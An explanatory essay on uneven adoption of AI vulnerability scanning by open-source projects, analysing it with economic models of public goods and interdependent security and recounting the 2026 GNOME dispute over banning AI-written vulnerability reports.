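# Security as a public good when software projects adopt AI scanning unevenly

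## What AI vulnerability scanning is, and why one project's choice can affect others

AI vulnerability scanning is the use of an AI model to search a program's source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make the software do something it should not allow. The model often also writes a test that reproduces each flaw, so that a person can confirm it. By 2026 these tools were finding many real and serious flaws, some of them in code that experts had examined for years. Some software projects run the scanners, some refuse them, and some cannot keep up with the results. Many of these projects are open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code, and volunteers run a good share of them. When a volunteer project declines AI scanning, most of the risk falls on the people who run software that contains its code, many of whom have never heard of the project.

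### Software made of other people's software

Programmers usually assemble applications from existing components, such as ones that open image files, encrypt connections, or handle dates. Each component is a dependency of the application. The project that makes the component is upstream, and everyone who uses it, directly or inside some other product, is downstream. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a developer who picks ten components may end up shipping hundreds.

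The security company Black Duck audits commercial software for open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*, an account of Black Duck's 2026 report, gives an average of well over a thousand components per codebase, many of which no developer on the team explicitly selected. Nearly every audited codebase contained open-source code, and more than nine in ten contained components that were several years out of date or showed no recent development. Black Duck sells tools for managing such components and looks only at commercial code, so its averages may not hold for software in general. The company's Tim Mackey told Help Net Security that teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of open-source projects. Thousands of products can therefore depend on code maintained by a handful of people.

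### Five steps from flaw to safety

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other widely used server software, divides the remaining work into triage, fixes and upgrades. If writing a fix and releasing it count as separate steps, the whole process has five: discovery, triage, repair, release and installation.

Finding vulnerabilities used to take a skilled reader of code or a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program malformed input until something breaks. Reports then go through triage, in which a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, checks whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious. CNCF's contributors say that each report can take hours or days to evaluate. A report may describe no vulnerability, for example if it says that a program allows administrator actions when only an administrator can run that program.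 GitHub and Microsoft also had to do this checking in a pilot, where thousands of raw AI findings yielded 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

Repair means writing a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability without breaking anything else. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

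The project then has to release the patch in a new version. Until it does, attackers may be able to read the patch in the project's public code and work out what it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped.

The last step is installation. Large companies can take over half a year to install a fix for client software on 90% of their machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. Dependencies make this step repeat. After an upstream library releases a patch, each product that contains the library has to adopt the new version, test it and release its own update before the end user has anything to install.

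A flaw that stalls at any of the five steps leaves users exposed, and scanning speeds up only discovery. AI models can also help sort reports and draft patches, but someone has to use them for that and take responsibility for the result. If a project's two maintainers can triage ten reports a month, they will triage ten whether a scanner sends them twenty or two hundred.

Public records so far largely fit this pattern. Lbath and colleagues counted 2.3 times as many published vulnerability records in 2026 as in 2025. The time from report to fix has hardly changed. In the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and passes them to vendors, the yearly median has stayed between 96 and 119 days since 2016. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase in published records to AI, since under 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, though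 finders may not always mention one.

### What scanners can do in late 2026

The most quoted figure comes from CyberGym, a benchmark that Wang, Shi and colleagues built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects (*CyberGym*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), AI models went from finding under 20% of these vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which are among the strongest at this work.

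The security company depthfirst explains in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that in the version of the CyberGym test most companies report, the AI system receives a description of a flaw that someone has already reported and patched. It has to locate that flaw in the old code and produce an input that triggers it. Attackers value this skill, but it is easier than discovering a flaw nobody has described. Several companies now report scores above 90%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), tests the whole process from discovering a flaw to patching it.

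Results on live software are better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues report that independent security firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them, and that the model reached this accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers had already searched for years. This figure doesn't measure the share of flaws in real software that the scanners miss, which nobody knows.

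Attackers can use similar models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests both kinds, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models level with closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Lbath and colleagues note that in October 2026, 94.5% of the reports from one openly published setup running on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true on a production codebase. They also point out that discovery and proof help both attackers and defenders, whereas patching mainly helps defenders. An attacker can start work on an attack after only the first of the five steps.

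This especially affects small projects. They used to have some protection because few experts would spend weeks on a little-known library when a browser flaw was worth far more. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), which takes this argument from the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, describes the old protection as a "subsidy paid by the scarcity of expert hours" that automation removes. A project that declines AI scanning still loses the protection it had in 2024, because its code is public and anyone can scan it. The maintainers' decision affects whether they learn of a flaw before an attacker does.

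### Four kinds of uneven adoption

Some projects refuse reports written by AI systems, which excludes accurate reports along with invalid ones. According to CNCF, people with no expertise can now produce real findings with little effort, and can produce convincing but invalid ones just as easily. A maintainer who works on the project in the evenings may reasonably prefer not to read either kind.

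Other projects don't object to scanning but never ask for it. Anthropic runs a free service, OSS Scanner, that sends findings no human has reviewed to projects that sign up. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, observes that this speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers. Staying out can be sensible. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which suggests that it doesn't suit every project. Anthropic also searches open-source software whose maintainers haven't signed up, and sends those projects the findings that pass human review.

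Other projects want scans but cannot get them. OSS Scanner accepts established projects with a critical effect on infrastructure or user security. Brand-new projects and most forks (copies of a project that develop separately) typically do not qualify. CNCF warns that the companies behind the most restricted models will not give every project access. A project can pay for its own scanning with an ordinary commercial model, and CNCF's contributors report good results with this approach, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that many maintainers lack the budget to match what attackers and well-funded defenders can run. These maintainers still have to deal with the reports that other people's scanners generate.

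Some projects receive findings and do not fix them. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629, though some of those reports were presumably recent. Sistany gives two reasons to worry about flaws that stay unfixed. Teams tend to make the easy repairs first, so the flaws that remain are more often in the basic design, and those are often the ones attackers most want. Also, anyone who steals the list of confirmed, unfixed flaws can skip discovery and triage. Sistany is writing about companies that decide to ship a product with known flaws, but a volunteer project with a long private backlog is in much the same position.

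Downstream users are left with vulnerable code in all of these cases, but the cases call for different remedies. Requiring projects to scan might change the behavior of maintainers who refuse reports or never ask for them. It would not help a project that has eighty confirmed flaws on file and nobody free to repair them.

### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

Suppose two volunteers maintain a small library that reads image files, and a thousand companies build it into their products. Scanning the library and fixing the vulnerabilities found would take the volunteers 40 hours. An attack through the library would do them little harm. Allowing for how likely an attack is, the work would save them the equivalent of two hours of trouble and each company the equivalent of ten. The companies together would gain the equivalent of 10,000 hours, but the volunteers will not do the work if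 they consider only their own interest. The companies' gain is an externality, a good or bad effect of a decision on people other than the one who decides.

No company steps in because each would spend 40 hours of work to save ten. Even a company that stood to save 60 would have reason to wait and see whether another went first, because the patch is a public good. The open-source licence lets everyone have it, and one company's use of it leaves no less for the next. Benefiting from such a good without helping to produce it is free-riding, which can happen without bad faith when a thousand firms each weigh their own hours of work against the hours they would save. Each company does have a direct reason to install the patch, because it protects only those who install it.

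People disagree about whether the volunteers in this example impose a risk on others or merely decline to do them a favour. Mackey takes the second view. He told Help Net Security that responsibility stays with whoever ships the product, and that a company that wants a change can copy the code and make the change itself. This argument seems right for the company but is less convincing for its customers, who did not choose the library, cannot see it and cannot fix it.

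Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought this vocabulary to information security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical failings. He opened with cash-machine fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. He also used an example from the economist Hal Varian, that people who would pay $100 to protect their own computer from a virus would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used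 to attack Amazon.

In *Security Economics*, a later memoir, Anderson called the field's origins "more complex" than the one talk that often gets the credit, and described his work with Varian at Berkeley. Camp and Wolfram had already compared an insecure computer on the internet to a source of air pollution in 2000.

The 2001 paper also includes a calculation that AI scanning makes newly relevant. In its example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find thousands, but will probably still miss the attacker's. Anderson put the chance of finding it within the year at 10%. On his own assumptions the chance is nearer 1%, because ten million hours is a hundredth of a billion. This correction strengthens his case.

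If AI multiplies the attacker's testing by a hundred, the attacker finds about a hundred bugs a year. If the defender's testing grows by the same factor, to a billion hours, the defender's chance of catching any given bug rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and the defender still misses about 37 of the attacker's hundred. A defender who declines to scan misses about 99. Anderson crudely assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that the two sides search independently. If attacker and defender run similar models, they may tend to find the same bugs, and scanning early would then help the defender more than in this calculation, provided that someone fixes the bugs it finds.

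## Economic models of shared security

Economists have modeled situations like that of the image library, where the people who could do the work gain little from it. The models help to work out who ends up doing the work and how much difference a single holdout makes. Few of them were developed with software in mind. They deal with city walls, military alliances, airline baggage and stolen cars.

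### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The usual assumption in economics was that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, correcting a diagram in an article of his from 1983, gave a rule of a different kind, X = min xᵢ. Here xᵢ is what person i contributes, and the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, carried the idea over to computer systems that several programmers and administrators keep running. He wrote x₁ and x₂ for the efforts of two parties and F for the protection that results, and compared three rules by imagining a city under attack:

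- Total effort, F = x₁ + x₂. One wall defends the city, and its strength depends on the work of all the builders together.
- Weakest link, F = min(x₁, x₂). The attackers come over the wall at its lowest point.
- Best shot, F = max(x₁, x₂). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

The system works with probability P(F), which rises with F at a decreasing rate. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ, so its expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian compared the Nash equilibrium, in which neither party can do better by changing only its own effort, with the social optimum, the effort levels that maximize the two parties' combined payoff.

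Suppose two companies, A and B, rely on the same system. Without any work the system is sure to fail, and after x days of work its chance of failing is e^(−x/10), so about every seven days of work halves the risk. A working system is worth 100 days of labour to A and 50 to B. A on its own would stop after 23 days, with the risk at 10%, because another day of work would reduce its expected loss by less than a day's labour. B on its own would stop after 16 days, with the risk at 20%.

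| Rule | What the companies do unprompted | Risk of failure | What is best for both together | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A works 23 days, B none | 10% | 27 days in total | 6.7% |
| Weakest link | Each works 16 days | 20% | Each works 20 days | 13.3% |
| Best shot | A works 23 days, B none; or B works 16 days, A none | 10% or 20% | 27 days by one company | 6.7% |

Under total effort, B does nothing, since A has already gone past the point where B would stop. Varian proved that, unless there is a tie, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, everyone else free-rides, and the total effort falls short of the optimum. He added that this party may not be the one that can do the work at the lowest cost, because it may simply have more at stake. For example, a bank might pay consultants to spend a month checking a library that the library's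 maintainer could check in a week.

Under the weakest-link model, B stops at 16 days and so does A, because more work by A would change nothing. Neither company free-rides, but the one that cares least sets the level for both. Lower levels can also be stable. If each company expects the other to do five days, neither gains by doing six. Hirshleifer and Varian both expected the parties to settle at the highest stable level, where both are better off.

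Varian treated best shot as equivalent to total effort, with A doing the work, but this seems wrong if B has already done its 16 days. A then gains nothing by adding seven, because only the better of the two efforts counts. A would have to do all 23 days itself, and in this example it does better to rely on B's work and accept a 20% risk. A less thorough scan by a small user can therefore discourage a more thorough one by a large user.

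The companies may also wait for each other. Suppose two companies would each save 60 hours if either spent 40 hours on a scan, and they decide at the same time without talking. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each scans with probability one third, so 44% of the time nobody scans. With ten such companies the figure is 64%, even though a single 40-hour scan would save the group 600 hours.

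Varian showed that when parties' costs differ, adding more of them improves security if it depends on total effort and weakens it if it depends on the weakest link. A larger group is more likely to include a party that can do the work cheaply, but also one for which it is very expensive. If all parties are identical, the weakest-link equilibrium is the social optimum, so the shortfall in the weakest-link case comes from differences between parties. These differences are large in open-source software, where one library may have a paid security team and the next a single retired maintainer.

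People in laboratories free-ride much less than the textbook theory of public goods predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested whether the rule for combining contributions explains some of this gap. They expected the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, and their results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules they tested. However, their players moved in turn, which makes high contributions easier to reach under weakest link. Varian showed that under this rule, when one party can see what the other has done, the two reach the highest stable level instead of getting stuck at a lower one. Maintainers who decide separately, without knowing what other projects do, lack this advantage.

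### Which steps follow which rule

Discovery is closest to best shot. One thorough scan of a library, passed on to its maintainer, can serve every company that uses the library, and a second scan with the same model probably adds little. A scan with a different model may find different flaws, so discovery also depends partly on total effort. Writing a patch is also best shot, because one good patch is enough for all users. Triage is nearer to total effort, since more hours from people who know the code clear more reports.

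Only a library's maintainers can put a patch into the official version. When they refuse AI-written reports, a company that finds a flaw can still repair its own copy, but other users don't benefit, so the best-shot effort is no longer a public good.

Installation protects only the company that does it, so none of the three rules applies between companies. Inside a company it is closer to weakest link, since one forgotten server may be enough to let an attacker in.

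An application with a thousand components is close to weakest link, because a serious flaw in any one of them may let an attacker in. A company therefore gains little from another scan of a well-maintained library, and more from a first scan of one that nobody has looked at. Real applications fall somewhere between weakest link and total effort. Hirshleifer's formula for such cases ranks contributions by size and gives the smallest the most weight, with weights falling as contributions get larger. It reduces to total effort when the weights are equal, and to weakest link when all the weight is on the smallest contribution.

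### Two parties that can infect each other

In *Interdependent Security* (2002), the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied security as a yes-or-no decision with a risk that passes from one party to another. They began with airlines. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta that passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection. Pan Am could have screened every bag it accepted from its own passengers and still lost the plane.

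In their game, each of two parties can pay a cost c to eliminate the risk that originates with it. A party that doesn't pay suffers a loss L through its own weakness with probability p. If the other party doesn't pay, the loss can also spread from that party with probability q, and a party's own spending can't prevent this. A second disaster adds no further loss because, for example, a plane can be destroyed only once.

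Suppose the other party has invested. Investing then costs c, and not investing costs pL on average, so it pays to invest if c is below pL. If the other party has not invested, an investor pays c and still faces an expected loss of qL. A party that does not invest faces pL + (1 − p)qL, where the factor (1 − p) is there because the second disaster matters only if the first has not happened. Investing is cheaper if

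c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL,

which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q). The ceiling is lower than before by pqL, which covers the cases where trouble would have come from both sides and protection at home would have saved nothing.

With p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and a loss of 1,000,000, a party is willing to pay up to 100,000 if the other invests and up to 80,000 if it does not. Kunreuther and Heal used the same probabilities in an earlier draft, with a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 95. At the larger scale a cost of 95,000 gives these expected costs for party A:

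| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | 95,000 | 295,000 |
| A does not invest | 100,000 | 280,000 |

A saves 5,000 by investing if B invests, but saves 15,000 by not investing if B does not. B faces the same choice, so there are two stable outcomes. Either both invest and pay 95,000 each, or neither invests and each expects to lose 280,000. Both outcomes are stable at any investment cost between 80,000 and 100,000. If neither party is investing, a believable promise is enough to change that, because each wants to invest once it trusts the other to do so.

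When the cost lies between 100,000 and 280,000, a promise no longer helps. Both parties would be better off if both invested, but each would rather let the other do it alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they need a contract, a payment or a rule that binds them.

The game can also produce lasting uneven adoption. If one party's cost is above 100,000 and the other's is below 80,000, the stable outcome is that only the party with the lower cost invests. This requires the two costs to differ by at least pqL, here 20,000. The cost of dealing with a scanner's findings can easily differ by more than that between a company with its own security team and a part-time volunteer.

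Kunreuther and Heal pointed out that a bomb destroys one plane, but one infected computer can infect all the others on its network. The most a party will pay for protection is therefore pL(1 − q)ᵏ, where p is the probability that it is infected directly if unprotected, L is the loss from infection, q is the probability that a given unprotected neighbour infects it, and k is the number of unprotected neighbours. In their network model, q cannot exceed p because a machine must catch a virus before it can pass it on. With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and a loss of 1,000,000, a party with no unprotected neighbours would spend up to 200,000. With one such neighbour it would spend up to 180,000, with nine about 77,000, and with 49 only about 1,100.

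The same formula shows how investment by some parties can tip the rest into investing. Suppose ten such parties each face a cost of 150,000. None will invest alone. A party will pay up to 162,000 if two of its neighbours are unprotected, but only 146,000 if three are. So if seven parties commit to investing, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbours and will invest out of self-interest. Heal and Kunreuther studied tipping among unequal parties in *You Only Die Once* (2003), and in *Interdependent Security: A General Model* they showed that the smallest group able to tip everyone is also the cheapest to win over.

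In experiments by Shafran (2010) with two stable outcomes, subjects rarely reached the one where everybody paid for protection, although it was better for all. They did slightly better in similar games that involved no decision about risk. *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments in which people repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma version. Whether players invested depended partly on the role of chance in the game, and even more on whether they could learn what the other player had chosen. This is some reason to publish which projects scan their code.

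### When the harm runs one way

In both the airline game and the network game, harm can pass in either direction. But between the image library and the companies that use it, nearly all harm passes from the library to the companies, and a flaw in a company's own code does not harm the library's volunteers.

Suppose a damaging flaw in the library would cost the volunteers 5,000 instead of 1,000,000. With p = 0.1, the most they would spend on scanning and repair out of self-interest is 500. With q = 0.2, their unscanned code costs a downstream company an average of 200,000 a year, so a single company would gain even if it paid for a 95,000 scan by itself. It makes sense here for q to be larger than p, because a flaw in a library can do all its damage elsewhere.

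The company can't get the volunteers to scan more by promising to scan all of its own code. The most they will spend on scanning stays at 500, because the company's scanning doesn't affect their risk, and this is true however many companies scan their own code. Someone has to change the volunteers' costs or their stake by paying them, doing the work for them or making them liable. The volunteers' decision does affect the company's. If they don't scan, the most the company will spend on its own code falls from 100,000 to 80,000, so neglect in one project can reduce scanning in another even though harm passes only from the volunteers' code to the company.

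Kunreuther and Heal's game assumes that an airline has no time to inspect bags arriving from other airlines, though they noted that El Al did so. A software company can likewise scan the open-source components it receives, an option the game leaves out. Scanning reduces the company's exposure, but if a thousand companies each scan the same library, they pay a thousand times for work that needs doing once. Each must then repair its own copy unless the maintainers accept a patch.

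Varian's notes on attackers give another reason to worry about a defender with a small stake. In his model, the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each unit of effort costs the attacker d, and a failure is worth w to the attacker. If the defender's ratio of cost to stake, c/v, is below the attacker's d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If c/v is above d/w, the defender has to make the maximum effort while the attacker continues. Volunteers with a small stake have a high c/v, and would rather stop than make that effort. If AI cut c and d by the same factor, it would not change which ratio is higher. But the defender's cost includes triage and repair, which have not become cheaper as fast as discovery, so c may fall less than d. Varian considered only small changes in effort, and a large enough attack might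 still be worthwhile where a small one isn't.

### One application with twenty dependencies

Suppose an application has 20 dependencies. Each has a 2% chance per year of a flaw that does damage if somebody scans it and fixes what the scan finds, and a 10% chance if nobody does. These percentages are invented to show the pattern. The application gets through the year unharmed only if all 20 dependencies do. If they fail independently, the probabilities multiply, and with k dependencies unscanned, the yearly risk of harm is 1 − 0.98^(20−k) × 0.90^k.

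| Unscanned dependencies | Yearly risk to the application |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% |
| 1 | 38.7% |
| 5 | 56.4% |
| 10 | 71.5% |
| 20 | 87.8% |

Scanning the last unscanned dependency cuts the risk by about 5.5 percentage points, while scanning one when all twenty are unscanned cuts it by only about 1.1. Either scan raises the chance of a safe year by about 9% in relative terms, but that chance starts at 61% with one unscanned dependency and at 12% with twenty. Refusing to scan therefore adds more risk, in percentage points, when more of the other dependencies are scanned.

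Varian assumes that extra effort brings less and less, but here the returns increase, which makes it hard to start. Suppose that a damaging flaw costs the company 1,000,000 and that scanning and repairing one dependency costs 25,000. The first scan is worth only about 10,800 to the company, so the company will not buy it. Covering all 20 dependencies would cost 500,000 and save about 546,000. A company that decided one dependency at a time would buy a scan only after someone else had taken care of ten. A buyer who considers the dependencies together, or a group of companies that share the bill, would reach the better result of covering all 20.

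Even with all 20 dependencies scanned, the application has a one in three chance of a security problem in a given year. Using only ten dependencies, all scanned, would lower the risk to 18.3%, which is a larger reduction than persuading the last project to adopt scanning. A company worried about one maintainer who refuses to scan should probably also ask how many of its components it needs.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in several ways. Two dependencies may contain the same smaller library, so one flaw affects both. If people scan all 20 with the same AI model, it is likely to miss the same kinds of flaws in each. One person who maintains several of the components may fall ill. When failures tend to cluster like this, the risk to a single application is lower than the table suggests. If each of the 20 dependencies has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the application's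 risk is 2% if they all fail together and 40% if no two ever fail in the same year, so the 33.2% for independent failures is near the top of the range. For society, shared failures may be worse, since a flaw in a widely used component hits thousands of companies in the same week.

Attackers also choose their targets. Kunreuther and Heal treated the probabilities p and q as fixed, though they acknowledged that terrorists might respond to airlines' precautions. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) therefore extends their game to deliberate attackers. If attackers look for the holdout, its 10% risk rises and the others' 2% risk may fall.

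### Displacement

A burglar who picks one of n identical houses at random robs each with probability 1/n. If one household puts up an alarm sign and the burglar avoids it, the risk to each of the others rises to 1/(n − 1). Kunreuther and Heal used this example to show that one household's protection can harm its neighbours. Criminologists call this effect displacement, and it depends on what the burglar can see.

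Lojack is a small radio transmitter, hidden in a car, that helps the police find the car if it is stolen. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available in the United States, while other crimes hardly changed. Thieves could not tell which cars had the device, so stealing any car in the area became riskier. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three devices prevented about one theft a year in central cities. Owners who bought the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional device was up to 15 times its cost, so people bought far too few.

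In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack free in certain models in four states, and its distributors made the protection visible by advertising which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. Because thieves could move between states, comparing states with and without the device would have been misleading, so he compared each group of cars with its own past. Theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 cars a year. In states without Lojack, theft of the same models rose by about 22 cars a year, which is 18% of the reduction. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, where the risk for these models rose by 156%. He found no clear shift to other models, probably because thieves wanted parts for particular cars. Visible protection still prevented far more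 thefts than it moved, but it put owners of the same models in neighbouring states at greater risk.

Software projects reveal a good deal about how well they are protected. An attacker can see whether a project refuses AI-written reports and can read its history of security fixes. Publishing a list of the projects that scan should help projects coordinate, but it also lets attackers identify the projects that don't. When Anthropic searches projects that have not signed up for its service, the effect may be closer to that of the hidden transmitter, because an attacker cannot tell in advance which code someone has already cleaned.

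The comparison with cars has limits. Lojack made it likelier that the police would recover the car and arrest the thief, whereas scanning removes the flaw without helping to catch anyone, so it can deter attackers only by making the search for flaws less rewarding. An attacker with a scanner can also search every project on a list, while a thief takes one car at a time. When searching is easy, attackers have less need to choose between targets, so protecting one project should push less of their effort onto others. Attackers still need time to turn a flaw into a working attack and find victims, so protecting one project could plausibly shift that part of their work to others.

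*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models well-meaning and malicious hackers who choose which systems to examine. Open systems are free to examine, closed ones carry a cost, and whoever finds a flaw first wins. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw, so more of them are willing to examine closed systems. The model suggests that, with enough hackers, closed systems are more likely than open ones to have their flaws found first by someone who will exploit them. Park and Park count a welcoming attitude to outside researchers as part of openness, so a project with public code can still be somewhat closed. Refusing AI-written reports may be worse than the closure in their model, because it hinders only people who want to report flaws, not attackers. However, the argument assumes that reported flaws get repaired, and if a project already has more reports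 than it can triage, encouraging more might only lengthen the queue.

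## GNOME: projects that refuse AI-written vulnerability reports

GNOME is a desktop environment for Linux that includes panels, settings, everyday applications and the libraries they run on. Distributions, the organisations that assemble Linux systems and send out updates, ship it to their users. Volunteers and employees of companies such as Red Hat write GNOME, and the maintainers of each GNOME project set their own rules on AI. In 2026 some of those rules led to a dispute over whether a project should reject a correct vulnerability report because an AI model wrote it.

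### The dispute from June to December 2026

The rule started with Loupe, GNOME's default image viewer. Its maintainer, sophie, announced that Loupe would no longer accept AI-generated contributions, and planned the same for her other projects. Many GNOME projects copied her wording. The rule covers code, documentation, artwork and issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests). A contributor may use AI to translate an issue into English but not to write one.

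Michael Catanzaro, a Red Hat employee, had tracked vulnerability reports to GNOME since November 2020. In *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), posted on 8 June, he asked the projects to make an exception for vulnerability reports and the results of automated code checks, though he didn't object to bans on AI-written code. In one four-week period he had reviewed more than 100 reports that he strongly suspected AI had written. Some were spam, but he now considered most such reports quite good.

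On 20 July, in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), Catanzaro announced that he would stop forwarding reports to projects that ban AI-written reports. Nearly every report now contained AI-written text, so forwarding one would break the project's rule. Instead, he would close the report in the GNOME security team's tracker and tell the project's maintainers that it existed. They could not read it, because GNOME maintainers have no access to confidential entries in that tracker. He had considered publishing these reports immediately, and asked readers whether to give all GNOME developers access instead.

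In the same post, Catanzaro cut GNOME's embargo from 90 days to 30 for reports made from 1 August. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, and both keep it secret until a patch is out or the embargo ends. In his experience, GNOME maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or never did, so the other two months only delayed outsiders from seeing the flaw and trying to fix it. The Linux kernel project had already dropped secrecy altogether for reports that seemed AI-generated, on the grounds that attackers can find the same flaws. Catanzaro thought that policy was unkind to maintainers.

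Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, passed the news to oss-security, a public mailing list on vulnerabilities in open-source software (Coopersmith, 2026). In the replies, Wheeler (2026) defended Catanzaro for doing what the projects had asked, but called their request absurd because refusing truthful reports puts users at risk. Pipping (2026) disagreed that Catanzaro was only following instructions, and argued that respecting the bans would mean forwarding any report that might be a person's own work and letting the project decide.

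Pipping seems right about this. The July rules deliberately treat reports with and without AI text the same, because reporters rarely disclose their use of AI and Catanzaro didn't want to guess. So a report written without AI doesn't reach a project that would have accepted it. Such reports are now unusual, so the loss is probably small. In another reply, Pipping (2026) said he hoped other projects would not copy the 30-day deadline, which would be hard to meet when several cases arrive together.

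Catanzaro (2026) went further on 2 October in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* He proposed that GNOME stop treating projects that keep the ban as suitable dependencies, and that those projects move their development off GNOME's servers. He thought that a project that bans AI-written reports "might as well ban all vulnerability reports".

By then he had stopped taking new reports himself. He had planned to stop on 1 November, but did so on 1 October because his departure from Red Hat moved up by two months. It's FOSS's *GNOME's Security Might Be in Peril as Lone Tracker Goes Off* describes the process a successor would inherit, in which reports came in through a web form and one person followed them on a wiki page that he updated by hand. Nobody had volunteered by 2 October. Catanzaro advised maintainers to ask Red Hat for their own CVE identifiers, the numbers under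 which public databases list known vulnerabilities. He had requested GNOME's himself and expected far fewer from then on, so a fall in GNOME's published vulnerabilities after October would be poor evidence that the software had become safer. He had also made reports public when their deadlines passed. Unless someone else does this, a report that a maintainer ignores may stay secret indefinitely.

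On 19 November Emmanuele Bassi, a leading GNOME developer, proposed a default AI policy for GNOME projects that had none. Bassi (2026), in *Exit Music for a Film*, describes it as preventing public use of language models and allowing private use, with every project free to replace it. Allan Day, interim executive director of the GNOME Foundation and a Red Hat employee, commented that the project should consult its corporate partners. Bassi saw this as bringing corporate interests into a community decision, withdrew the proposal and stepped back from GNOME, as did several other volunteers. Day (2026), in *On the AI RFC*, replied on 7 December that the comment had been a personal opinion and that nobody at Red Hat had directed it. The Foundation had no position on AI, so each project's own rule still applied.

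### Why maintainers refuse, and the replies

Many maintainers distrust AI reports because of their experience with them. Between June 2024 and February 2026, GNOME ran a bug bounty programme that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities in three of its libraries. According to Catanzaro, reviewers accepted 14 of the 26 reports submitted in 2024, 33 of 150 in 2025, and 24 of 122 in the first eight weeks of 2026. He asked for the programme to close because he could not keep up with the AI-generated reports.

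These figures support both sides of the argument. The accepted share fell from more than half to a fifth, so reviewers were checking five reports for each one they accepted. But by the end, accepted reports were arriving at about 160 a year, up from 33 in 2025, so refusing all reports would have meant missing more real flaws than ever before. Some rejected reports also described real security problems, partly because Catanzaro had narrowed the range of flaws that qualified.

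Catanzaro blames the money for the bad reports and says that people who aren't hoping to be paid do much better work. When a reader of the June post compared AI reports to an attack that overwhelms a server, Catanzaro replied that only the image editor GIMP was then receiving many, that they were good, and that duplicates were the only problem. He gives no acceptance rate for unpaid reports, and Bassi's account from November is very different, describing security reports full of text that maintainers had to ignore, written to get publicity through a CVE. The two men worked on different parts of GNOME, so both accounts may be accurate.

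Invented flaws were still appearing in the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog found AI had made up 54 of the 55 vulnerabilities published from one code repository. They still reached the US government's official database.

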